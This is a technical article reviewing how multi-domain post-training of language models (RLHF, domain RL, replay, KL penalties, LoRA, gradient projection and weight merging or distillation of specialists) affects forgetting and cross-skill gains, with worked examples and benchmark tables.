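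Most of the coding gain came from RLHF, even though the researchers had removed mathematics and competitive programming from its prompts. In the 14-billion-parameter model, RLHF raised the LiveCodeBench v5 score by 9.1 points, and coding RL added only 2.8. After RLHF, the models rambled and repeated themselves less, so they made better use of their limited tokens. Mathematics RL had little effect on the larger model's coding but raised the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's v5 score by 2.2 points. These gains are smaller than those in NVIDIA's earlier experiments, probably because the new models already reasoned well.

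The drop in IFEval scores shows how two rewards can conflict. The preference model rewarded qualities that people like in an answer, sometimes at the expense of following strict instructions, and some RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval. In early experiments with the next stage, rewarding the model for following instructions lowered its ArenaHard scores. A program that checks only whether a summary is under 300 words, for example, gives full marks to a bad summary of the right length.

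For the models that always reason, Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two rewards:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(s) & \text{if the answer obeys the instructions,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the preference model's score for an answer relative to its scores for other answers to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. An answer of average quality gets a reward of 1.5 if it follows the instructions, and any answer that doesn't follow them gets 0. For the unified model, the researchers kept the simpler reward but trained instruction following only in non-reasoning mode. This still greatly improved its instruction following in reasoning mode.

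### Why did the models forget so little?

Wang and colleagues give four reasons:

- RL is on-policy, so the model keeps practising old behaviour that still earns a reward. In SFT, examples from earlier domains disappear unless researchers put them back.
- RL rewards good outcomes and doesn't force the model to reproduce exact tokens, so knowledge that remains useful tends to survive.
- The rewards in different domains mostly agree. For example, less rambling helps in all of them. Forgetting can still occur when rewards conflict sharply and the prompts are similar.
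- The researchers kept overlap between the prompts to a minimum and moved from general domains to specialised ones, so that general training wouldn't overwrite specialised skills.

The first two reasons can't be enough to explain why several skills improve together, because they apply equally to the RL experiments in which Yang et al. and Cai et al. found large losses. The third is consistent with the drop on IFEval, where prompts were similar and rewards conflicted.

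There is some evidence for the fourth. When Wang and colleagues left mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage in an early experiment, the AIME 2025 score was 2% lower. But they removed those prompts because a preference model judges mathematics less reliably than a program does, so the lower score may have come from bad rewards rather than from overlap. They also report, without giving the scores, that results were much worse after swapping the order of RLHF and instruction following. They had originally put mathematics and coding first, but found that models were better at mathematics after RLHF and then needed fewer steps of mathematics RL.

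A fifth possible reason is that broad SFT before RL had already taught the models to answer in every domain, whereas Yang and colleagues and Cai and colleagues started from base models. *To Mix or To Merge* also used broad SFT first and found little interference when it mixed five domains. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on a mixture of their RL data, so their results show that training in sequence can work but don't show whether it works better than mixing.

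### Mixing data in supervised fine-tuning

Researchers studied data mixtures in SFT before RL on reasoning became common. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (2023), Dong, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's original LLaMA models on mathematics, coding and chat. They measured mathematics with GSM8K, coding with HumanEval, and chat with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores responses out of 10.

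| Training | 7B: mathematics | Coding | Chat | 33B: mathematics | Coding | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate specialists | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.9 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 6.6 |
| All mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.8 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.1 |
| Coding → mathematics → chat | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.7 |
| Coding and mathematics → chat | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.0 | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.4 |
| Same, with a few old examples in the chat stage | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.7 |

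Training on mixed data lowered mathematics performance very little. In coding, the smaller model solved about 6 fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the larger one about 13 fewer. But a model with 13 billion parameters did better at coding with mixed data than with coding data alone, so the evidence of a conflict in coding is weak.

Training on the skills in sequence made the models lose much more of their mathematical ability. Dong and colleagues recovered much of the loss by adding 1/256 of the coding and mathematics examples to the final chat stage. In the 33-billion-parameter model, this raised the mathematics score from 44.2 to 56.4, close to the specialist model's 57.9, without lowering the chat score.

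When the researchers used only 1/256 of each data set, mixing generally helped, perhaps because examples from other domains added useful variety. With all the data, mixing tended to reduce performance compared with specialists, but the drop was smaller when they removed mathematics and coding conversations from the chat data. The drop may therefore have come more from different styles of answer to the same task than from differences between tasks.

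Dong and colleagues concluded that the ratio of general to specialised data mattered little compared with the amount of each. Researchers have since tried to choose the proportions systematically. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) predicts the loss in each domain from the mixture's proportions, accounting for how domains affect one another, and then looks for proportions that work well for every domain.

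*DomainPilot* (2026) estimates how quickly each domain's loss falls, then runs small experiments to adjust the domains' proportions in the training data by up to 20%. With Qwen3-1.7B, the new mixture raised scores by up to 3.8% on LiveCodeBench v5 and 3.6% on a test of using software tools, and by about 2% on a knowledge test and AIME 2024, without additional data or computing. The AIME gain equals only about half a question, but the results suggest that better proportions can improve several skills at once.

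### Conditions for improving together

Researchers have tested some of the conditions behind these results directly. Others are inferences from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways.

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The training data covers every skill that matters | Tested | Coding problems prevented the coding loss in Li and colleagues' mixture, and a few old examples reduced forgetting in Dong and colleagues' models |
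| Training in sequence uses a suitable order | Tested in one small model | Yang and colleagues tried every order of two sets of three domains |
| The rewards don't conflict | Partly tested | Wang and colleagues found that a reward for obedience alone harmed chat, but gave no scores for it |
| The model practises each domain enough | Inferred | Puzzle scores were lower in mixtures that went through the puzzles fewer times |
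| Pretraining covered the domain well, if the skill is to improve without its own data | Inferred | Mathematics, coding and science gained most from other domains in Cheng and colleagues' experiment |
| The model has learned all the domains through SFT before RL begins | Inferred | Interference was small in two studies that started this way and often large in models that went straight from pretraining to RL |

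The last condition could matter most to developers, since current models usually go through broad SFT before RL. A direct test would repeat Yang and colleagues' worst sequence on a version of the same model that had already gone through broad SFT.

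## Which constraints on training protect other skills?

A developer who adds a skill to a finished model can protect its other skills by limiting how training changes the model. Replay, which mixes some old data into the new training, has the best evidence. Other methods penalise changes in the model's answers, train only a few added parameters, or remove the harmful part of each update. These other methods have worked in some experiments and failed in others.

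### Replay

OpenAI used replay to repair InstructGPT. In its final form, the RLHF stage maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $y$ is its answer to the prompt $x$, and $r$ is the score from the preference model. The $\beta$ term penalises answers that have become much more probable than they were after SFT. The $\gamma$ term is the replay, which rewards the model for still predicting passages $z$ of pretraining text.

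Replay undid most of the model's losses on reading and translation tests and hardly changed how much the contractors liked the answers. OpenAI tried raising $\beta$ instead, but that lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

Replaying even a small amount of old training data can help protect a model's other skills. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), including 1% pretraining text in the training mix substantially reduced forgetting. When the researchers trained a very small model on scientific papers, a small pool of distinct pretraining text was enough for short runs, but a model that sees the same passages too often starts to memorise them. These results measure how well a model still predicts pretraining text, not how well it solves problems. But Dong and colleagues recovered most of their models'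 lost mathematical ability with only 1/256 of the old examples, so the effect isn't limited to text prediction.

Replay doesn't necessarily slow new learning. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay reduced forgetting of general web text, as did introducing the new data earlier. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that replay also made models learn the new domain better, as if they had up to 2.06 times as much data on it. The paper adds that replay can't replace early exposure, because models that had seen the new domain during pretraining kept their advantage however much general text the researchers replayed later.

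Replay also allows faster training with little forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained models with 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish. Without replay, a high learning rate in the Spanish stage caused more forgetting of English. With replay, models trained at a high rate reached the same level of Spanish in fewer steps and still forgot little English.

The method worked badly in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, where researchers mixed 10,000 general chat examples into 10,000 safety examples. Qwen2.5-7B ended up less safe and less capable than after safety training alone, with a GPQA score of 23.6 instead of 34.2. Training also took 4 hours and 5 minutes instead of 1 hour and 49 minutes, and the model processed over six times as many tokens.

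The choice of replay data may explain this. The chat examples came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models, so they weren't a sample of what Qwen had learned before, and training on them may itself have caused some forgetting. Developers who fine-tune another company's model often have this problem because they don't have its original training data. They could get around it by having the model write the replay answers itself.

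### A KL penalty

The $\beta$ term in InstructGPT's objective is a KL penalty. OpenAI added it to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the preference model, but it might also limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues, in *Retaining by Doing*, write the usual form as

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The case for the penalty rests on results such as those of Shenfeld and colleagues, in which KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting.

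The penalty also limits learning, especially on tasks that the model can hardly do yet. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Maximising $J$ then multiplies the model's original odds of being right by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$, this factor is about 148, so a model that starts out right 40% of the time can reach 99%, but one that starts at 1% can reach only 60%.

Experiments on planning show the same trade-off. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a strong penalty made it harder for a model to learn new planning problems, but without any penalty the model kept losing what it had learned in supervised fine-tuning.

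Chen and colleagues, however, found that removing the penalty rarely increased forgetting. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports the same for a long sequence of tasks, although training without the penalty became unstable on the later tasks.

These effects may be weak partly because the penalty, like on-policy training itself, covers only answers to the new training prompts. During chat training, it won't reflect a decline in mathematical skill unless the prompts include mathematics. Replay covers the old skills directly. *Forgetting in Language Models* combines the two ideas in some experiments by applying a KL penalty to old text.

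A KL penalty is cheap to try, since it requires only a copy of the starting model to score each answer.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices. A matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and the width of $B$ is the rank. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a LoRA of rank 16 trains 131,072 parameters, 0.8% as many as $W$ contains. Most developers use LoRA to save memory, but it also restricts how the model can change.

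Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared it with full fine-tuning, in which every parameter can change. They trained models on code or mathematics, either with more pretraining or with instructions and answers, and then tested earlier abilities such as common sense. These are the average scores on those earlier abilities:

| New training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
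|---|---|---|
| Code, more pretraining | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, instructions | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, more pretraining | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 55.9 | 56.7 |

LoRA preserved 7 to 10 points more than full fine-tuning after training on code, but less than 1 point more after training on mathematics. The mathematics pretraining text was mostly English sentences, so it probably caused less forgetting. The LoRAs in the mathematics rows also had a rank of 256, and lower ranks generally led to less forgetting.

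In that paper, models trained with LoRA also learned less, so they might have forgotten less simply because they had changed less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) tested this by comparing models that fitted the new task equally well, and those trained with LoRA still forgot less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA models forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. The researchers associate the extra forgetting with "intruder dimensions", which are strong new directions in a weight matrix that don't resemble any of the original ones.

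In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, SFT and then DPO on safety data lowered the IFEval score of Llama 3.1 8B from 67.3 to 43.3 with full fine-tuning and to 16.8 with LoRA. The learning rate may explain LoRA's lower score here too, but the result shows that training few parameters does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

Adding a penalty can make LoRA more protective. The method in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) estimates which weights the old skills are most sensitive to and penalises changes to those weights most. It preserved about 4 percentage points more of the old skill than plain LoRA. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further, but the models then learned the new task less well or more slowly. This method, too, needs some old data to make its estimate, and the estimate worked better with a broader sample.

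### Removing the conflict from an update

Gradient projection uses the old task's gradient to decide which part of an update to remove. If the gradients of tasks A and B conflict, meaning that $g_A \cdot g_B < 0$, the method replaces $g_A$ with

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\, g_B.$$

In the earlier example, $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-0.6, 0.8)$, so the inner product is $-0.6$ and $g_B$ has length 1. The projected gradient is

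$$g_A' = (1, 0) + 0.6 \times (-0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48).$$

Its inner product with $g_B$ is $-0.384 + 0.384 = 0$, so to first order the update no longer harms B. Its inner product with $g_A$ is 0.64, so a step of the same size makes 64% of the original progress on A. In general, projection keeps a share of $1 - \cos^2$ of the progress, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. At a cosine of −0.9, it keeps only 19%.

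The protection is only approximate. Suppose again that B's loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter. With a step size of 0.1, the projected update moves that parameter by 0.064, and B's loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times 0.064^2 \approx 0.02$. This is much less than the 0.11 rise without projection, but these small increases can add up over thousands of steps.

When a model trains on both tasks at once, the usual method projects each gradient against the other and adds the results. In the example, $g_B$ becomes $(0, 0.8)$ and the sum is $(0.64, 1.28)$. This is 1.6 times the plain sum, $(0.4, 0.8)$, so projection lengthens the step without changing its direction. The same happens for any two conflicting gradients of equal length. If their lengths differ, projection gives the shorter gradient more weight than the plain sum does. Some of the benefit of projection may therefore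 come from rebalancing the tasks, which developers could also do by changing the mixture.

### Modular gradient surgery

Cai and colleagues apply this two-way projection separately to each module of the network, a method they call modular gradient surgery. If the gradients for mathematics and chat conflict in one attention module but not elsewhere, only that module's update changes. Projection on the whole model can miss such a conflict, or change every module because of a conflict in a few.

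They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B by RL on mathematics and chat in equal parts, and then repeated the experiment with instruction following as a third domain. The table gives averages over 11 tests:

| Method | Llama, two domains | Llama, three domains | Qwen, two domains | Qwen, three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 25.9 | 27.3 | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| Projection on the whole model | 30.1 | 30.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
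| Projection by module | 30.2 | 32.6 | 44.9 | 45.0 |

Surgery raised the two-domain averages by 4.3 and 4.5 points. Most of the gain came from projection itself, since applying it module by module added only 0.1 and 0.7 points.

For Qwen, two-thirds of modular surgery's gain over plain mixing came from one chat test, AlpacaEval, on which surgery scored 59.3 and plain mixing 26.2. A model trained only on chat scored 57.2, so something had gone wrong with the plain mixture. Adding instruction data to the mixture raised its chat average from 38.0 to 49.3 and cut surgery's overall lead to 0.4 points. Surgery's advantage for Llama was more robust, at 5.3 points with three domains.

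Surgery didn't noticeably limit either skill. Qwen scored 60.0 in mathematics, compared with 61.3 after training on mathematics alone, and it scored higher in chat than the model trained only on chat. The projections took 163 seconds in a run of about 30 hours, but the method has to store a separate gradient for each domain. Cai and colleagues varied the share of mathematics in the plain mixture but didn't search for the best proportion.

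### Projection in safety training

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses projection to protect general ability during safety training. Its method computes gradients on small sets of general examples, about 200 per set, and converts them into perpendicular directions of length 1. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, each safety gradient $g$ becomes

$$\tilde{g} = g - U U^{\top} g.$$

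Unlike the rule for conflicts, full projection removes the overlap with the general gradients even when that overlap is helpful. If $g_B$ in the example were $(0.6, 0.8)$, a step on A would also lower B's loss. Full projection would cancel that benefit and reduce progress on A by 36%.

The researchers compared the method with alternatives on two chat models. The table averages four safety tests and six general tests after SFT on safety data:

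| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: safety | General ability | Llama 3.1 8B: safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Plain SFT | 85.4 | 53.7 | 79.8 | 47.0 |
| LoRA | 88.1 | 52.5 | 77.7 | 45.6 |
| Replay | 68.4 | 52.0 | 65.2 | 46.5 |
| Projection | 83.1 | 55.7 | 80.1 | 48.7 |

Projection prevented about 60% of the loss in general ability for Qwen but lowered safety by 2.3 points. For Llama, it prevented about three-quarters of the loss without lowering safety. Training with projection took 61% longer than plain SFT but less time than replay.

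These averages are more informative than the paper's headline figure, the mean relative gain. For Llama after SFT and DPO, projection raises that figure from 19.7% to 33.0%. But the rise is entirely due to SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, on which the model scored 0.3% without projection and 3.3% with it. If SimpleQA is excluded, the mean relative gain is slightly lower with projection.

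The reference data determines what the method protects. Without projection, DPO on safety data lowered Qwen's SimpleQA score from 3.3% to 1.6%. Projection with a direction computed from truthfulness data kept the score at 3.2%, but with a direction from helpfulness data it fell to 1.9%. The directions also go out of date during training. When the researchers computed them only once, the score fell to 1.5%, about the same as without projection.

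None of the six general tests specifically measures mathematics or coding, though MMLU includes some mathematics. The replay baseline is also weak, since the researchers tried only one data set in one proportion. The largest model had 8 billion parameters.

### CARE-RL

Full projection can also stop a model from learning things that would help its old skills. In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) therefore treat helpful and harmful overlap differently. They trained Qwen3-4B by RL on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics. After each stage, their method finds the few directions that account for 95% of the change in each layer's weights, and treats these as the directions in which the model acquired the skill.

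In later stages, the method splits each update into parts along these directions and a remainder. It multiplies parts that continue an earlier change by 1.2 and parts that reverse one by 0.2, and leaves the remainder alone. Zhang and colleagues compared other choices for the two factors. The last column gives the average drop in domains that the model had already trained on:

| Treatment of overlap with earlier changes | Average score | Drop in earlier domains |
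|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.3 | 1.5 |
| Remove all of it | 48.7 | 0.4 |
| Shrink reversals only | 49.5 | 0.9 |
| Amplify continuations only | 49.8 | 2.1 |
| Do both | 50.7 | 0.7 |

Removing all the overlap protected other skills best but held back new learning, so the average hardly rose.

CARE-RL also includes a better reward model for chat, so the first row isn't a fair baseline for its change to the updates. With that reward model alone, the average was 49.4, so changing the updates added about 1.3 points, roughly half of the total gain. Without the new reward model, changing the updates raised the average from 48.3 to 49.5, compared with 47.8 for plain mixing and 49.3 for modular surgery. The chat average alone has a standard deviation of over 1 point, so CARE-RL's updates and modular surgery are effectively tied.

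Zhang and colleagues report similar gains for Qwen2.5-7B, but their baselines are doubtful. Eleven of the 16 test scores for the two models trained in sequence without protection also appear in Cai and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, although the two teams used different training data. Four of those 11 appear under different tests. Until someone explains this, the comparison on Qwen3-4B is the only usable one, and it comes from a single random seed.

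### Correcting the previous step

Projection compares gradients at one moment, so it can't detect an update that reverses the previous one. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin and colleagues designed a method to address this problem. Every domain contributes to each update, but one lead domain gets more weight, and a different domain leads the next update.

The method then scores the leading domain's new answers with both the current model and the model from one step earlier. If the last update made a token less probable, the method slightly discourages the next update from making it more probable again. The correction is strongest for tokens whose probability fell most. It is small overall, and its spread is 3% of the spread in the ordinary training signal.

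Lin and colleagues compared this method on their four-domain mixture with a KL penalty, modular surgery, and CGPO, another team's method that uses curvature estimates. They used Qwen3 models with 30 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Method | 30B: average | 30B: coding | 8B: average | 8B: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.8 | 33.1 | 22.4 | 17.5 |
| Plain mixing | 43.0 | 26.0 | 35.1 | 21.2 |
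| KL penalty | 43.1 | 25.4 | 37.0 | 22.5 |
| Modular surgery | 45.6 | 38.6 | 32.7 | 8.8 |
| CGPO | 45.3 | 38.4 | 35.3 | 18.3 |
| Cross-step correction | 48.2 | 45.3 | 37.4 | 21.7 |

On the larger model, the cross-step method scored 2.6 points higher than modular surgery and turned a 7-point loss in coding into a 12-point gain. It did not help instruction following, where the score fell from 21.0 to 19.3.

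The new method had much less of an advantage on the smaller model, where a simple KL penalty came within 0.4 points of its average and beat it in three of the four domains. Modular surgery did worse than plain mixing, mainly because its coding score collapsed. The same KL penalty had almost no effect on the larger model, so a method's results on one model are a poor guide to its results on another.

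The cross-step method also seems fragile. When Lin and colleagues gave all domains equal weight but kept the correction, the smaller model's average fell to 18.2, lower than before RL. Replacing the ranked corrections with random ones had a similar effect. A drop this large suggests that training broke down, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often this might happen with other data or settings.

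### Are the baselines strong enough?

None of the studies of the four methods from 2026 compared its method with a mixture whose proportions, learning rate and KL penalty the researchers had tuned with equal care. The choice of mixture can matter a lot, since in Cai and colleagues' results for Qwen, adding one data set to the plain mixture removed nearly all of the advantage of surgery.

Ding and colleagues also tried CGPO in their four-domain experiment with Qwen3-4B and found no advantage over plain mixing. The table gives the mathematics score and the average over all four domains:

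| Training | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Four domains in sequence | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| The same, then replay of all four | 63.5 | 65.8 |
| The same, then mathematics briefly | 66.0 | 66.4 |
| All four mixed from the start | 64.8 | 65.6 |
| All four mixed, with CGPO | 61.9 | 65.3 |

Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences between the averages mean little. The differences in mathematics are larger, and the simplest remedy did best there. After training, Ding and colleagues identified which skill had declined and briefly trained the model on it again. This works only for losses that a developer thinks to measure, whereas replaying varied old data can also protect skills that nobody tests.

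## Is it better to train specialists and combine them?

Combining specialists gives about the same scores as training one model on every domain at once, but it takes more computing unless the specialists already exist. Developers can combine them by weight merging, which is arithmetic on their parameters and takes almost no computing, or by training a new model to imitate each specialist in its own domain. Both methods can restore skills that a model lost in an earlier stage of training.

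### Blending a model with its earlier version

The simplest kind of weight merging blends two versions of one model. If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before a stage of training and $\theta_1$ for the parameters afterwards, the blend is

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a parameter that training moved from 0.20 to 0.30 goes back to 0.25.

A simplified calculation shows why this can be a good compromise. Suppose the old skill's loss is lowest at $\theta_0$, the new skill's loss is lowest at $\theta_1$, and each rises with the square of the distance from its minimum. Halfway between them, the old skill's loss has risen only a quarter as much as it would at $\theta_1$, while the new skill keeps three-quarters of its improvement. Real models don't do quite so well. The blended Qwen model in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* kept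 60% of the gain in safety and avoided 56% of the loss in general ability.

Blending also gave the best compromise between reward and old skills in the RLHF experiments by Lin and colleagues. With PPO, blending did much better than KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

The comparison with replay was closer. Blending did better in translation, but the paper contradicts itself about the other two skills. Its introduction says blending also did better in reading comprehension, while its results section says replay did better there and blending did better in common sense. Replay may have struggled because the pretraining data was so large. The researchers replayed up to four times as much text as they used for RLHF, but this was at most about 0.1% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, so it could easily have missed examples that some skills depend on.

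The effect of blending also varied by layer. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three parts and blended one part at a time. Blending only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the scores on older skills, compared with the model after RLHF. They suggest that early layers handle basic features, such as the meanings of words, which every task needs. The two versions of the model may have learned somewhat different features for the same purpose, and a blend that uses both is less likely to fail.

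They therefore developed a version that gives each part its own value of $\alpha$ while keeping the average fixed. A blend with an average of 0.4 might use 0.5 for the early layers, 0.4 for the middle and 0.3 for the last. To choose the values, they collected about 2,000 high-reward answers from the model after RLHF and looked for the blend most likely to produce them.

This gave a better trade-off than a uniform blend with all three preference-training methods tested, and with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Dividing the network into six or nine parts worked slightly less well than three, because the finer division raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension.

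### Task arithmetic and TIES

To merge several specialists, a developer first subtracts the starting model's parameters from each specialist's, which leaves only the changes that training made. Task arithmetic adds these changes together, multiplies them by a constant $\lambda$ and applies the result to the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_0).$$

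If the specialists changed a parameter in opposite directions, the changes partly cancel. A method called TIES tries to prevent this in three steps:

1. Keep only each specialist's largest changes and set the rest to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes that have the same sign as the total.

The table works through an example with four parameters. TIES keeps the two largest changes from each specialist, and $\lambda$ is 1.

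| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from mathematics training | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Change from coding training | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Plain average | +0.35 | −0.15 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Task arithmetic | +0.7 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.4 |
| TIES | +0.6 | −0.8 | 0 | +0.4 |

Only coding training changed parameter 4, and plain averaging halves that change. With five specialists, averaging would cut it to a fifth. Task arithmetic keeps the full change to parameter 4 but loses most of the mathematics change to parameter 2. TIES keeps both changes but discards the coding change to parameter 2, so a merge can still make one specialist's skill worse.

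Merging can also help when all the models learn the same kind of task. *Disperse-Then-Merge* split ordinary instruction data into portions, trained a model on each and merged the models. On knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, this did better than selecting the data more carefully or restricting the training. The paper suggests that biases in the data cause part of the alignment tax. If so, merging may help because each model learns the biases of only its own portion, and combining the models dilutes them.

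### On-policy distillation from several teachers

On-policy distillation, which matches a student's token probabilities to a teacher's on the student's own answers, can use several specialists as teachers. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Take a prompt from one domain, and choose the specialist in that domain as the teacher.
2. Have the student write an answer.
3. For each token in the answer, calculate how probable the teacher and the student each find it, given the text so far.
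4. Make the token more probable if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and less probable if it is lower.
5. Repeat with new prompts and new answers from the updated student.

The strength of the push on a token $y_t$ is

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer up to that point. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, then $a_t = \log 3 \approx 1.1$. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, then $a_t = \log 0.1 \approx -2.3$. Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, $a_t$ is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so the training reduces that divergence.

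Ordinary RL gives an answer a single score, which every token in it shares. Distillation gives each token its own score, so the student gets much more information from one answer. However, the teacher and student must divide text into the same tokens, which they do automatically when both come from the same starting model.

In the off-policy version, the specialists write the answers and the student learns to reproduce them through SFT.

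### A direct comparison with mixed training

*To Mix or To Merge* compared combining specialists with training one model on all domains together. The researchers first gave Qwen3-4B-Base SFT on 14 million examples. They then used 400 steps of RL each to make five specialists, in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and the use of software tools, and combined them in several ways. They trained the single model on all five domains for 1,000 steps.

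The table shows scores on nine benchmarks. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of very hard expert questions, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. The distilled model learned from all five specialists by on-policy distillation.

| Test | After SFT | Mathematics specialist | Coding specialist | Science specialist | Instruction specialist | Tool specialist | Distilled | Mixed |
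|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 55.2 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 54.6 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 57.7 | 60.8 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 58.9 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 54.3 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| HLE | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| GPQA | 42.7 | 58.5 | 46.6 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 46.1 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
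| IFEval | 79.5 | 80.6 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 90.9 | 81.3 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| IFBench | 38.4 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 59.5 | 40.8 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Average | 48.0 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 55.5 | 51.4 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

The specialists show very little cross-domain interference. Only three of their 45 scores are lower than the SFT model's, each by less than 1 point. The mathematics, coding and science specialists each improved on the other two domains' tests. Training on mathematics raised the LiveCodeBench v5 score from 55.9 to 59.6, and it raised the GPQA score more than training on science did. Training on other domains alone did not noticeably improve tool use. But the distilled and mixed models both beat the tool specialist on BFCL, so the other domains did help once the model had also practised using tools.

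The distilled and mixed models are practically tied. The researchers ran five of the nine tests, including GPQA and LiveCodeBench v6, only once, so differences of a point or two on those tests mean little.

Mixed training took 10,051 GPU hours. Training the five specialists took 15,779 hours and distillation another 1,452, so the mixed model used 58.3% as much GPU time as the distilled one. The coding specialist accounted for 6,404 of those hours, because coding answers are long and the programs take time to check.

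The researchers also tried stopping each specialist after 200 steps, for a total of 1,000. The merged model then averaged 57.0, while the mixed model averaged 61.2. This comparison probably favours mixing slightly, because it matches the two methods on training steps rather than computing. If each specialist's steps all took about the same GPU time, the shortened runs used around 7,900 GPU hours, about a fifth less than mixed training.

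### How the merging methods compare

The best weight-merging methods came close to distillation without any further training:

| Method | Average of nine tests | LiveCodeBench v5 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 53.7 | 58.9 | 40.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.2 | 58.0 | 61.6 |
| TIES | 61.0 | 60.8 | 54.8 |
| Off-policy distillation | 60.5 | 64.0 | 60.9 |
| On-policy distillation | 61.6 | 63.3 | 59.2 |

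Three other variants of weight merging had average scores between 60.7 and 61.0. Plain averaging did much worse, most likely because it shrinks each specialist's changes so much. It scored 40.8 on IFBench, barely above the SFT model's 38.4 and far below the instruction specialist's 59.5.

The average scores are close, but task arithmetic shows a trade-off between coding and instruction following. It kept all of the instruction specialist's skill but scored 7 points lower in coding than the coding specialist. Both kinds of distillation scored within 2 points of the two specialists on these tests.

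Merging pairs of specialists with TIES shows how much the choice of partner matters. These are the coding scores after merging the coding specialist with each of the others:

| Merged with | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 58.9 |
| Mathematics | 60.4 | 57.2 |
| Science | 63.8 | 60.0 |
| Instruction following | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| Tool use | 66.5 | 62.9 |

Merging the mathematics and coding specialists raised the AIME 2024 score from 77.7 to 80.3 but lowered the LiveCodeBench v5 score by 4.6 points, even though mathematics training had improved coding. The coding specialist probably already had most of the reasoning skill that mathematics training provides, so it gained little from the merge and lost some of its own changes.

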